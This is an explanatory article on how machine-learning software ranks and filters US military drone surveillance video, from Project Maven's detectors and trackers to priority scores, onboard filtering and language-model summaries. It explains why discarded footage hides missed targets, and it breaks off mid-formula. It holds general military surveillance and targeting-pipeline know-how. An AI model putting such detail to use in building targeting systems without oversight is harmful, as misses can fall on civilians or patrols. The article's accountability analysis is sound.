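# AI that ranks and filters drone surveillance, and the problem of overseeing it

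## Drone surveillance, its analysts, and why machines now sort the footage

A surveillance drone is an uncrewed aircraft that films an area, often for many hours, and transmits the footage to people on the ground. The US armed forces collect far more of this footage than their analysts can watch. Since 2017 they have used machine-learning software, which learns patterns from examples people have labelled, to help decide which footage analysts see first and which they never see. If the software shows an analyst harmless traffic, the analyst soon notices the mistake. Much of the difficulty in overseeing these systems comes from important clips that the software leaves out, because no analyst sees them and so nobody has reason to notice the error.

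### What a drone records and who watches it

The basic product of drone surveillance is full-motion video, which is continuous video rather than still images. *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, describes the cameras on the Predator and the Reaper, two medium-altitude drones. One is a colour television camera for daytime use that records 30 frames a second, and the other is an infrared camera that works by day or night. Both cover such a small patch of ground that people in the trade compare the view to looking through a soda straw. A pilot and a sensor operator control the aircraft and its camera over a satellite link, typically from a base in the United States. They usually point the camera at whatever a ground unit's commander has asked to see.

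The same video goes to analysts elsewhere. Air Force analysts work in a worldwide network of sites called the Distributed Common Ground System. The sites now consist of specialised analysis teams, and each normally serves one region of the world, according to the U.S. Air Force fact sheet *Air Force Distributed Common Ground System* (2025).

The analysts' work is called exploitation. They watch the raw footage, identify and describe what it shows, and report it as intelligence. The military places this step between processing, which converts the raw signal into a form people can use, and dissemination, which delivers the result to whoever needs it. RAND found that a video crew had a supervisor, at least one analyst watching the screen at all times, and at least one who talked to the pilot, the sensor operator and the ground unit. Official standards called for seven people, but the larger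 sites usually had only three or four.

In a 2015 investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, republished by Truthout as *How Private Sector Is Cashing in on Pentagon's "Insatiable Demand" for Drone War Intelligence*, several analysts described how their observations reach a drone's crew. One analyst watches the video. A second, the screener, decides whether an observation is worth typing into a chat channel, and a third compares the picture with maps and other data. The pilot and sensor operator read the chat at another base, where a mission coordinator checks that they have missed nothing important. One analyst, a private contractor at a Florida airbase, said that an entry suggesting hostility is hard to take back once the crew has read it. His is a single account, but it is relevant to automated sorting because a machine can label footage even before a screener comments on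 it.

Analysts also go back to recorded video to look for more information. NIMA, the US imagery agency of the time, called this "follow-on exploitation" and distinguished it from real-time viewing. After a roadside bombing, for instance, analysts can rewind the video to see who planted the bomb and where that person came from.

The analysts the Bureau interviewed said they spent 80 to 85 per cent of their time on long-term surveillance in which very little happens, and those at the Florida base worked twelve-hour shifts. About one in ten people in Air Force exploitation units was a civilian official or a contractor.

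### More footage than people

In Air Force usage, a patrol keeps one area under watch 24 hours a day, seven days a week. RAND found that in 2011 a single Predator or Reaper patrol could require as many as 192 people, including 30 who only analysed video. These numbers allow for shifts, leave and illness, so only a handful of the 30 analysts would be watching at any one time. In 2017, US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, collected an estimated 700,000 hours of video, or about eighty years of continuous footage. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, cites that estimate of the hours.

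RAND expected new cameras to give the Air Force about 3,900 separate views to watch by 2015. At 30 analysts per view, that would take 117,000 people, equal to a third of the active-duty Air Force. RAND called this a fictitious "scare number" and showed that realistic crew sizes alone would halve it. Lieutenant General Larry James, then the Air Force's intelligence chief, nevertheless cited a RAND finding, almost certainly this one, that the service would need more than 100,000 analysts by 2016. "We have to let the machine do all that," he concluded, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Let the Machine do It*. The service had about 6,000 analysts at the time, by James's own rough figure in the magazine's *Focusing ISR*. The shortage was real, but part of the public case for automation rested on a figure that RAND itself had rejected.

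RAND found evidence on whether each analyst could watch more screens in British experiments of the early 1970s. People watched staged footage of a prison and pressed a button when they saw something suspicious. They caught every incident with one screen, 83 to 84 per cent with four or nine, and 64 per cent or less with sixteen. Performance also dropped in the second hour of viewing, which is a concern for analysts working twelve-hour shifts. The footage came from fixed cameras on prison grounds, so the percentages will not carry over to drone video, but there is little reason to think that the limit on how many screens a person can watch well would disappear.

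Sources seem to disagree about how much drone footage went unwatched before software began sorting it. RAND wrote in 2012 that Air Force analysts had to observe everything their drones collected. Allen (2017), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that most of the Defense Department's sensor data disappeared without anyone looking at it. The most likely explanation is that RAND was describing Air Force video with a crew assigned to it, while Allen was describing the whole department, including its small tactical drones. This fits an episode from 2016, when Frank Kendall, a senior Pentagon official, was watching video from tactical drones in Baghdad and asked who was analyzing it. According to the Modern War Institute, the answer was that no one was. Sorting software should therefore be compared with this earlier practice, in which footage went unseen for lack of staff,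 rather than with an imaginary one in which people watched it all.

### Four jobs for a machine

Software can take over several different parts of the work, though public discussion often treats them as one. It can detect objects, using a trained model that marks and labels them in an image and gives each a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A detector that only draws boxes on live video leaves the whole picture in front of the analyst. Software can also filter, withholding footage that seems to contain nothing of interest. It can filter by object or by change detection, which Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, describes as finding departures from a known baseline across a wide area. It can rank the footage that remains. And it can summarise, replacing footage with a count or a written description. Allen found analysts doing this by hand, counting cars and people on the screen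 and typing the totals into a spreadsheet.

Filtering and ranking together make up prioritisation, and a small invented example introduces the terms used to judge it. Suppose a drone has recorded ten clips of a road, and an analyst wants every clip that shows a truck. A detector gives the four clips with trucks scores of 0.95, 0.88, 0.66 and 0.33. The six without trucks receive 0.74, 0.58, 0.41, 0.37, 0.20 and 0.08, the higher ones perhaps because a shadow or a shed looks like a truck from above. The threshold is the score below which the analyst does not see a clip. At a threshold of 0.5, five clips reach the analyst. Three show trucks and two are false alarms, which are irrelevant items the machine flags. The truck that scored 0.33 is a miss, a relevant item the machine does not flag. It is in the discarded set, along with everything else the machine ranked too low for a person to review.

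Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly relevant, here three of five. Recall is the share of truly relevant items that the machine flags, here three of four. Whoever moves the threshold trades one against the other:

| Threshold | Clips shown | Trucks shown | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 75% |
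| 0.3 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 50% | 100% |

An analyst can calculate the filter's precision from the clips it displays, but to calculate its recall, someone must also review the discarded footage.

Armed forces usually present such software as a decision-support system, meaning that it gathers, ranks or recommends and leaves the formal decision to a person. This is accurate for the clips that reach the analyst in the example, who judges each one and may reject them all. But the analyst never judges the truck at 0.33, and no later approval, however careful, can correct that. Ranking has much the same effect when time is short. An analyst with time for only three clips sees those scored 0.95, 0.88 and 0.74 and misses the truck at 0.66, although it cleared the threshold. *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)* (Cordova, Millard and colleagues, 2013) recommended using software to focus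 analysts' attention on "significant video frames". This is a sensible answer to the volume problem, but it means that something other than the analyst must determine beforehand which frames are significant. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, without enough checking, adds to the difficulty.

Pierson judged in a paper current to January 2026 that American intelligence and defence organisations still did most of their imagery work by hand. The paper argues for faster adoption of software, so Pierson had some reason to stress the lag. But Pierson is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, and few outsiders are as well placed to know.

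### From video search to Maven

Attempts to automate the analysis of drone video began well before the current systems. In 2008 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sought bids for VIRAT, a programme to make drone video searchable (an analyst might ask for all footage in which three or more people stand together) and to raise alerts during live operations. Airforce Technology reported that the software company Kitware built a system from it for analysts at the Air Force Research Laboratory. Mind's Eye, a DARPA project with twelve research teams, aimed to recognise actions, which its planners called the verbs of a scene, whereas earlier work had mostly dealt with objects, the nouns. Meanwhile, cameras were advancing faster than the software. Gorgon Stare, a set of cameras that the Air Force first fielded on the Reaper in 2011, covered several square kilometres at once, at two frames a second.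 ARGUS, a 1.8-gigapixel camera that the Air Force later built into Gorgon Stare, could cover some 100 square kilometres. The full images were too large to transmit in real time, so the Air Force planned to send its ground sites only smaller views cut out of them, which meant that some selection took place before any analyst viewed the footage or any detection software processed it.

Maven, the programme that brought machine learning to drone video in the field, grew out of complaints like Kendall's. A Pentagon working group formed in October 2016 and recommended adapting commercial computer vision, and Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, founded the programme on 26 April 2017. His Department of Defense memorandum, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), gave the team the first task of fielding technology to "augment or automate" the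 exploitation of drone video in the campaign against Islamic State, beginning with object detection, classification and alerts. The team focused at first on 38 classes of object, according to a 2017 Department of Defense news report, and the first algorithms reached analysts that December. Allen writes that the department chose drone video because outside experts had advised it to start with a problem where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous. Counting cars fits that description, but a contractor told the Bureau of analysing the same kind of video that "when you mess up, people die," and Allen himself warned that such footage can also help to determine whether someone is a lawful target. Maven has since grown far beyond drone video, and its users now work mainly through the Maven Smart System, an interface built by Palantir.

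### Who can catch an error

Responsibility for finding mistakes in this work is shared by people from the analyst at the screen to members of Congress. The analyst compares the machine's label with the picture and can reject the label. The supervisor answers for what the crew reports and can ask for a second look. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation examines how a system performs in realistic use. Inspectors, chiefly the department's Inspector General, can audit a programme or investigate a complaint from outside the chain of command. Both offices received copies of the founding memorandum from Work. Congress controls the money and can call officials to account, and in 2020 negotiators from both houses agreed to the Pentagon's request for $250 million for Maven.

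## How the sorting works: from raw video to a ranked list

Several programs together determine which clips an analyst sees. A detector marks objects, a tracker joins the marks into paths, and other software compares the result with past activity and other intelligence before a scoring rule places it in a queue. This description combines public standards, product manuals and research papers, which each cover parts of the process. A given system may skip steps or run them in a different order.

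The example in this section is an invented 40-second clip at 30 frames a second, or 1,200 frames. A pickup truck drives along a country road, passes behind a row of trees for six seconds and stops at a walled house. Someone gets out, is visible for about a second, and goes inside.

| Step | Goes in | Comes out | Discarded | Who can set it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Labelled images | A detector | Kinds of object not on the list | Programme staff and labellers |
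| Detection | One frame | Boxes with a class and a score | Low-scoring boxes | Developer, sometimes the user |
| Tracking | Boxes from many frames | Paths on a map | Very short paths | Developer, for a given type of object |
| Activity and pattern of life | Paths and past records | Alerts | Movement within the normal range | Vendor and customer |
| Fusion | Alerts and other intelligence | A combined record | Fine differences in confidence | System integrator |
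| Scoring | Combined records | An ordered queue | The separate reasons behind each score | Commander's staff and integrator |
| Threshold and display | The queue | Clips on a screen | Everything below the cut | The unit or the user |

### Training, detection and tracking

A detector is trained on images in which people have drawn boxes around objects and labelled them with classes such as "truck" or "person". During training, the software adjusts its internal values until its own boxes closely match the human ones. It learns only the classes that people have labelled. *French AI firm to process drone footage for automatic threat detection* (Gosselin-Malo, 2024) describes a vehicle detector from the French company Preligens with categories for civil, armoured, military and electronic (radar) vehicles. A militia's pickup doesn't clearly fit any of them, so the choice of categories is one way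 bias can enter before a drone takes off.

*War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a doctoral dissertation, argues that data is the main constraint on military machine learning. One difficulty is that the data goes out of date. *Machine Learning for Intelligence* (Voutaz, 2025), a review for the Swiss defence procurement office, discusses concept drift, in which the world changes and no longer matches the examples a model learned from. A detector trained on dry summer roads may do badly in snow. One remedy is to add a newly trained model when drift occurs, but someone has to notice the drift first, which is harder if its only effect is that the detector misses more objects.

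The trained detector then processes the clip frame by frame. It produces many candidate boxes, merges those that overlap heavily and drops those with very low scores. The truck might score 0.9 on the open road and 0.4 in the shade. Other software uses the aircraft's position and the camera's angle to work out where each box lies on the ground. Maven's first detector, which ran on video from small ScanEagle drones, worked with Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps tool that put each object on a map, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

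NATO armed forces exchange this kind of video in a common format, and the video stream can also carry detections. *OGC Testbed-16 Full Motion Video to Moving Features Engineering Report* (Beaufays, Stanbridge and Smith, 2021) explains the format and shows how to turn separate detections into tracks, the paths of single objects over time. The format's detection reports cover objects that appear to be moving, so the truck may drop out of the stream once it has parked.

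The tracking method is fast enough for live video. Each detection in the first frame starts a track. The software estimates the object's speed and direction, predicts its next position, and looks for a new detection within a set radius of that point. If two tracks could match the same detections, the software chooses the pairing with the smallest total distance between predicted and actual positions. It closes a track that has had no match for some time.

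These settings determine whether the software recognises the truck when it comes out from behind the row of trees. At 15 metres per second, the truck should reappear after six seconds, 90 metres further on. If it slows to an average of 10, it will have travelled only 60 metres in that time and will be 30 metres short of the predicted point. With a search radius of 20 metres, the software finds no match and starts a second track, as if for a different truck. A radius of 40 metres would join the two halves of the track, but it could also join the truck to another vehicle nearby. If the software keeps an unmatched track open for only five seconds, it will have closed the first one before the truck reappears. Beaufays and colleagues found that the method works well once a developer has tuned the radius and the waiting time for a certain type of moving object, so values that suit trucks may work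 badly for motorcycles or pedestrians.

The system is more likely to lose the person outside the house. A person seen from high above covers few pixels, and the detector might mark them in only four of the 30 frames in which they are visible. Beaufays and colleagues suggest deleting tracks with only a few detections because many come from video glitches, but they warn that an isolated detection is not necessarily false. A rule that every track must have at least ten detections would delete the person's track and keep only the truck's.

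### Activities, patterns of life and other sources

The next step turns movement into events. A simple rule might report a stop whenever a vehicle's track ends within 20 metres of a building. Developers can also train a model on labelled examples of an activity, such as digging or loading. Either way, the result depends on the tracks. If the trees have split the truck's track in two, the software can still report that a truck stopped at the house, but not where it came from.

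Software can also look for anything out of the ordinary, without a list of suspicious activities. Analysts use the term "pattern of life" for the regular habits of a place or a person. Suppose that an average of two vehicles a night have stopped at the house, with a standard deviation (roughly, the usual distance from the average) of one. Tonight there are five. A common measure of how unusual this is divides the difference from the average by the standard deviation:

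(5 − 2) ÷ 1 = 3

If the customer has set the alert level at 2.5, the software raises an alert. A family gathering would also produce a 3, while two vehicles carrying weapons would produce a 0 because two is the normal number. Voutaz warns that information may disappear when analysts reduce a problem to a series of numbers over time. In this example, the count doesn't include who came or why.

Someone also has to choose the baseline. If drones watched the house only in winter, the first busy summer evening will look abnormal. A salesperson told Gosselin-Malo that Preligens could set up pattern-of-life alerts in its product for each customer. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence in ISR Operations* (Cook 2021), by a colonel in the Canadian air force, proposed that software compare live footage with historical data and alert the sensor operator to changes. Analysts would then respond to cues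 and alerts instead of sifting through raw data. This would relieve the people who now spend most of a shift watching nothing happen, but they would also see less of the ordinary life they could compare an alert with.

Fusion adds evidence from other sources. Voutaz describes starting from an object's coordinates and looking for other data from the same place and time, such as phone photographs, social media posts or radio signals. US Central Command's version of the Maven Smart System drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. For the clip, fusion might add evidence that someone's phone was near the house when the truck arrived. An error of 30 metres in the position of either the phone or the house could link the phone to the wrong house.

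Cook expected fusion to raise confidence when sources agree, and suggested that software could flag conflicts for operators to examine more closely. The gain from agreement depends on the sources being independent. If two independent sources are each wrong one time in five, both will be wrong one time in 25. But if the drone was over the house because of the phone signal, and the software treats the truck's arrival as confirmation of that signal, the chance of error may barely fall.

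Sources also express confidence in different ways. Palantir's *Overhead CV Detection*, part of the documentation for the company's defence software, allows detections to be labelled HIGH, MEDIUM or LOW. Palantir's *Intelligence*, another part, requires different confidence systems to fit a common scale from 1 to 5. A common scale allows a radio intercept and a video detection to be sorted in one list, but it loses detail. If an integrator counted everything from 0.7 upwards as HIGH, later steps could not distinguish a detection at 0.71 from one at 0.98. The detection record also has a field for the model that produced the detection. An investigator would need this to trace a run of errors to its origin, but the field is optional.

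### The priority score

The clip now has a place in a queue to be found for it. A simple rule, invented here as an illustration, multiplies three numbers:

score = confidence × importance × urgency

Confidence is the detector's score, from 0 to 1, averaged over the clip. Importance is a weight from 1 to 10 that staff assign to each kind of event. Urgency also runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a delay would make the footage less useful. Suppose four clips arrive together and an analyst has time for two.

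| Clip | Confidence | Importance | Urgency | Score | Rank | Rank if vehicle stops have importance 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person digging beside a road | 0.50 | 9 | 0.9 | 4.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Armoured vehicles on a highway | 0.90 | 8 | 0.5 | 3.60 | 2 | 3 |
| Pickup stopping at a house | 0.80 | 5 | 0.8 | 3.20 | 3 | 2 |
| Crowd at a market | 0.95 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.14 | 4 | 4 |

With the original weights, the analyst watches the digging and the armoured vehicles. If a staff officer raises the importance of vehicle stops from 5 to 6, the pickup scores 3.84 and displaces the armoured vehicles, even though the footage and the detector haven't changed.

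Multiplying the three numbers also affects the ranking. Suppose the digging figure is harder to make out, and its confidence is only 0.35. Its score falls to about 2.8, and it drops to third place despite having the highest importance on the list. Suppose instead that the rule added the numbers, with importance divided by ten so that each had a maximum of 1. The digging clip would then total 2.15, against 2.20 for the armoured vehicles and 2.10 for the pickup, so it would rank second and the analyst would still see it. Multiplication favours events that are easy to recognise from the air, so an adversary who hides well lowers the confidence and therefore the priority.

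The idea behind such rules predates Maven. *From Data to Knowledge to Action* (Horvitz and Mitchell, 2010) describes a model that estimates how likely something is, followed by a decision analysis that weighs that likelihood against the benefits and drawbacks of acting. Importance and urgency are rough stand-ins for those benefits and drawbacks. The military video format can record this kind of result because each detection can carry a priority as well as a confidence level.

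Importance weights can come from the commander's plans. In US Army practice, the staff draw up a "high-payoff target list", which ranks the enemy assets whose loss would most help the friendly plan. Palantir's *Target Priority* defines a number for each type of target, attached to such a list and optionally to a particular area. This number gives the order in which to engage targets, not the order in which to watch footage. If an integrator used it for both, analysts would first see whatever the plan already treated as worth striking, and footage suggesting that the plan was wrong might have no weight.

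Cook suggested that the weights could instead come from software that monitors analysts' searches and recommends material, much as Netflix recommends films. Nobody would set the weights directly. They would depend on what analysts had looked for before, so an inspector who asked why the market clip ranked last would find that no officer had decided it.

### The threshold and the analyst's screen

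Some systems show the whole queue in order, while others hide everything below a threshold. Users of commercial video software can often set the threshold themselves, for each class of object, as Linker Vision's *Detection Settings* explains. A sensible setting depends on what each kind of error costs. If p is the probability that a clip is relevant, M the cost of missing a relevant clip and F the cost of watching an irrelevant one, then a clip is worth showing when

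p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F ÷ (F + M)

If missing a relevant clip is nine times as bad as viewing an irrelevant one, the threshold should be 0.1, far below the intuitive 0.5. This calculation works only if the scores are real probabilities, so that about one in ten clips scored 0.1 is relevant. Detector scores often don't match real probabilities unless developers correct them.

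*Should Video Intelligence Deliver A Confidence Score Or A Yes/No Verdict?*, a page by the video software company Wowza, applies similar reasoning to recorded footage. It recommends a lower threshold for archive review because the score there ranks the queue without filtering it. This is true only if the analyst reaches the end of the queue. Pedersen's patent, *Priority delivery apparatus and method*, describes a network that ranks updates to target tracks for receiving computers, each of which can analyse only so many updates in a given time. An analyst's limited time also acts as a threshold, as in the earlier example of the ten clips, and this threshold changes with the workload even though no official has decided to change it.

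By this point, several steps could have discarded the clip, and their losses compound. If five successive steps each keep 95 per cent of the relevant clips they receive, and their errors are unrelated, together they keep 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. A contractor could truthfully report 95 per cent recall for every component even though the whole system lost almost a quarter of the relevant clips.

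In the Maven Smart System, potential targets in live drone or satellite video appear inside a yellow box, and users can review and validate the labels, according to CSIS. The box draws users' attention to a truck, for example, but no box marks a person whose short track the software deleted.

How a system hides material also affects whether anyone notices a bad filter. Vectra's *AI Triage in detail*, a manual for network-security software, discourages customers from using filters that hide alerts entirely, because analysts then struggle to notice when a filter is too broad. The company prefers a rule that has the same effect on the score but leaves the alert where analysts can look at it. The same reasoning applies to drone video. Palantir's sample code for detections contains a small case of the problem. According to the code's comments, a program that follows a filtered set of detections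 receives the same "removed" notice whether an item has been deleted or no longer meets the filter. The sample then deletes the item from its own list, so an analyst would see it disappear without explanation unless the developer added one.

### Filtering on board the drone

A drone's data link may be too slow to send all its video to the ground. If a small drone's video needs 6 megabits a second and its link carries only 2, it can send a third of its footage, or all of it at much lower quality. Detections take up far less data. If each one needs 100 bytes and there are ten in every frame, 30 frames a second come to only 0.24 megabits a second. A computer running the detector on board can therefore send a running list of objects, along with the few clips that seem to matter most.

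What a reviewer can check afterwards depends on what happens to the remainder:

| The drone sends | The rest of the video | What a later reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| All video, with detections attached | There is none | False alarms and misses |
| Selected clips | Stays on board for ground staff to copy after landing | Both, once the drone is back |
| Selected clips | The drone overwrites it | False alarms only |
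| Detections without video | The drone overwrites it | Neither, except by comparison with other sources |

When the sorting happens on the ground, a unit that distrusts its threshold can lower it and run yesterday's footage again, or wait and rerun the footage with a better detector. It can do neither if the drone has overwritten the footage. Storing the footage on the aircraft keeps both options open, unless the drone crashes or an enemy shoots it down. The onboard computer also has limited power and space, which may force developers to use a smaller and less accurate model, even though nobody can repeat its selection once the footage is overwritten.

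The military video format partly records what the drone leaves out of its reports. ImpleoTV's *Supported MISB 903 (VMTI) tags*, a software company's guide to the format, lists one field for the total number of targets detected in a frame and another for the number reported. The number reported can be lower than the number detected but not higher, according to ImpleoTV's *VMTI Field Dependencies*. If the drone detected twelve objects and reported four, a reviewer on the ground would at least know that eight had been left out. Neither number includes objects that the detector never marked, so the difference understates how many objects are missing from the report.

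Even this record needs software to read it. The documentation for RidgeRun's *LibMISB*, a code library that handles the format, lists the number of reported targets among the supported fields, but not the number detected. RidgeRun offers to add fields on request. An agency that wanted to know how many detected targets its drones leave unreported would have to request a field for the number detected and then store that number.

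### What language models add

Language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text, and vision-language models also accept pictures. In 2025 and 2026, developers applied them to drone imagery in research and connected them to military systems. The models add plain-language search, written summaries and draft reports to the chain.

A common search method converts each clip and the analyst's request into lists of numbers, so that footage and descriptions that match have similar lists. The software then ranks the clips by how similar their lists are to the request's. An analyst could search for "a pickup stopping at a walled house" even if nobody had trained a detector on that event, which is close to what DARPA wanted from VIRAT in 2008. A supervisor could also use the method for oversight, searching discarded footage for things that the detector's list of classes left out, provided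 the agency had kept that footage. The weakness is that a similarity ranking always has a top ten, even if the archive contains no such truck. Voutaz makes a related complaint that generative AI, which produces text or pictures, "always delivers a result."

Researchers have also tested models that decide where to look. In *FlySearch* (2025), a model controls a simulated drone with a camera and has to find an object from a written description. In a real flight, a wrong decision would mean that the drone never filmed the object, so the object would be missed even before any onboard filtering.

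Summaries and reports often rest on the output of earlier steps. CSIS reports that Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and identify patterns over time. Palantir has also published an example in which drone detections went to an AI assistant that produced insights and suggested next steps. A model that works from detections alone has no access to the video. For the invented clip, it would receive only a truck, a time and a place. Its draft might read "one vehicle arrived; no persons observed", stating that nobody was there because a track had been deleted.

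Small mistakes can grow in the same way when a model does look at the pictures. *Drone-PUR* (2026), which introduces a new test for drone imagery, notes that earlier research on visual reasoning found that errors over fine detail can undermine later conclusions. It adds that a change in the drone's viewpoint can alter how objects look and confuse a model about direction. A truck moving up the screen may be driving north, or south if the drone has circled round. A report that says the truck was leaving the house when it was arriving could be fluent and detailed and still mislead its readers about the main event.

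Invented detail is the best-known new error. *UAVBench and UAVIT-1M* (2026), a set of tests and training data for drone images, grades captions on four levels: none of the caption is invented, less than half is, more than half is, or all of it is. The scale measures how much of a caption is false, not how much harm the falsehood could do. A long caption that was accurate except for saying that the person at the house had a rifle would receive the second-best grade. The same tests measured how many words each model's captions shared with reference captions. Five models with seven or eight billion parameters, none of them adapted to drone images, scored between 0.1 and 11.2 out of 100 on one set of captions and between 20.6 and 54.2 on another. Word overlap is a crude measure, since a correct caption can use different words, but phrasing alone is unlikely to explain scores near zero.

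Omissions are harder to notice, because every sentence in an incomplete summary can be true. Some systems convert a video into a few still pictures before a model reads it. *AirVista-II* (Lin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes one method that takes six frames at equal intervals and arranges them in a grid. From the 40-second clip, this method would take one frame about every seven seconds, or six out of 1,200. The person outside the house, who is visible for one second, would have about a 15 per cent chance of appearing in one of them. From an hour of video, the method would take one frame every ten minutes. *AirVista-II* also describes models trained directly on video, and any system can sample more frames if it has the computing power, so Voutaz's claim that large models do not take time into account at all is too sweeping. An analyst who reads a summary still needs to know how many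 frames it was based on.

The third new error is lost uncertainty. A detector attaches a confidence score to each box. *UrbanVideo-Bench* (2025), a test that uses drone video of cities, requires the model to choose one option from A to E and give a reason, but its answer template has no place for a degree of confidence. That is reasonable in a test. In a report, the model would write the same sentence whether "truck" was barely more likely than "van" or almost certain, and the reason it gave could make the weaker answer more persuasive. Developers could reduce the problem by passing the detector's score to the language model and setting which scores correspond to "possible" and "probable".

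Published tests cover only part of what a fused report requires. *AeroGround* (2026) reports that most earlier benchmarks for drone imagery used only aerial views, and it introduces one that pairs them with views from the ground. Many real tasks require a model to recognise the same object from both positions. An analyst can check whether the model did this correctly in a draft by going back to the video and the ground reports, but checking every draft this way would use up much of the time the drafts were meant to save.

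## Theory: why a ranking can hide its own errors

Most drone footage contains nothing an analyst needs, so a filter has to find a few relevant clips among a very large number of irrelevant ones. This imbalance limits what anyone can learn about the filter from the clips it shows. Researchers worked out most of the theory in other fields, mainly medicine, criminal justice and lending, but the arithmetic is the same for drone video.

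### Rare events

Suppose a filter sorts 100,000 clips, of which 100 are relevant. It flags 90 per cent of the relevant clips (its recall) and 1 per cent of the irrelevant ones (its false-alarm rate).

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Discarded | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Precision is 90 ÷ 1,089, or 8.3 per cent. With the filter, analysts watch about 12 clips to find a relevant one, instead of about 1,000. They may well think the filter is poor, though, because they still reject eleven clips for every one they keep. The ten relevant clips it missed are among 98,911 that nobody opens. Only about one discarded clip in 9,900 is relevant, so an analyst who opened a few dozen would almost certainly find nothing and could reasonably conclude that the filter was working.

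Accuracy alone doesn't show how well the filter works. The filter sorts 98,991 of the 100,000 clips correctly, or 99 per cent, but one that flagged nothing would sort 99,900 correctly, or 99.9 per cent.

The number of confirmed hits doesn't reveal recall either. Suppose that the next month an armed group moves more supplies and uses motorcycles instead of trucks. There are now 180 relevant clips, and the filter finds only half of them. Analysts see 90 hits among 1,088 flagged clips, almost the same as before, but misses have risen from 10 to 90. Analysts who see only the flagged clips could not tell that recall had fallen, because the increase in relevant clips kept the number of hits steady.

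### Errors that leave a record

When an analyst rejects a false alarm, the system can log the rejection, and developers can use the log to correct the detector. A miss produces nothing to log, so an agency usually learns of one only through some other event, such as a roadside bombing. A miss that has no such result will probably stay unknown.

This gives units a reason to raise the threshold. If analysts complain about rejecting eleven clips for every useful one, a higher threshold quickly reduces the number they have to reject. A manager can measure that reduction, but nobody records the loss of recall.

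D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes finding the same asymmetry while advising a company that made small loans. If the software predicted a default and a loan officer approved the loan anyway, the repayment record showed whether the software was right. If the software would have approved someone the officer turned down, there was no loan and so no record. D'Amour points out that the observable errors mostly hurt the lender, while the unobservable ones mostly hurt the applicant. The harm from errors in drone surveillance divides in a similar way. False alarms take up analysts' time, but a miss may harm a patrol that drives into an ambush, or a family that nobody counted before a strike.

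### Selective labels

Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that person. A prediction program tested on cases with known outcomes is therefore tested only on people judges chose to release, who are not a random sample of all defendants. Medical researchers have long known a related problem as verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). If only some patients receive the definitive test for a disease, and doctors choose them because they look ill, estimates of how well another test works can be wrong.

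In drone surveillance, the label is the analyst's judgement of whether a clip was relevant, and analysts normally label only the clips that the filter flagged. An agency that measured recall on these clips alone would always get 100 per cent, because the filter flagged all of them.

Missing labels are easier to recover for drone video than for bail decisions. Nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but an analyst can still watch and label a clip that the AI filtered out, if the agency has kept it. Labeling these clips takes a lot of work. The problem is much closer to the bail case when the aircraft overwrote the footage or never recorded the scene because it was flying elsewhere.

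Lakkaraju and colleagues used the fact that some judges release more people than others. Their method, called contraction, starts with the defendants whom a lenient judge released, because the court knows what they did after release. The program then picks some of them to hold until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and researchers compare the two sets of results. Armed forces could try something similar with two units that use different thresholds. In the earlier ten-clip example, a unit with a threshold of 0.3 would see the truck that scored 0.33, and could show what a unit with a threshold of 0.5 had missed. Neither unit would learn anything about clips that scored below 0.3.

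Statistical corrections for missing labels usually assume that every item had some chance of review. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because cases that people find very easy to rule out never enter the labelled data. A fixed threshold breaks the assumption, since clips below it have no chance of review. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses another complication, which is that the person who selected the cases may have had information that the software lacked. An analyst might open a clip because a patrol has just called in. A fair comparison between the analyst's choices and the software's may then give only a range of possible answers.

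### Retraining on what analysts have seen

Developers can improve a detector by retraining it on analysts' decisions, but it may improve more on some targets than on others. Suppose the 100 relevant clips in the first example show 80 trucks and 20 motorcycles. The filter finds 76 of the trucks (95 per cent) and 14 of the motorcycles (70 per cent). Motorcycles make up 20 per cent of the relevant clips but only about 16 per cent of the confirmed hits.

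Retraining on the reviewed clips gives the model 999 corrected false alarms, which should raise its precision, but none of the four trucks and six motorcycles it missed. Models already tend to recognise a class less well when it appears less often in their data. *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems* (Bode and Bhila, 2024) calls this class-imbalance bias. Developers can counter it by adding artificial examples of the rarer class, but they first need to know that the class is underrepresented.

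The damage is greater if developers treat every unopened clip as empty. The ten misses then enter the training data as examples of irrelevant footage, and the model learns to give similar clips even lower scores. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes the more careful approach of using experts' decisions as labels where they consistently agree. That would be sensible for hours of empty desert, but a mistake where the analysts all shared the same blind spot. The method is meant for cases where there is reason to believe that agreement comes from expertise.

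### The cost of looking

The obvious remedy is to open some discarded clips at random. If the 98,911 discarded clips include ten misses and reviewers open n of them, the chance of finding at least one miss is approximately

1 − (1 − n ÷ 98,911)¹⁰

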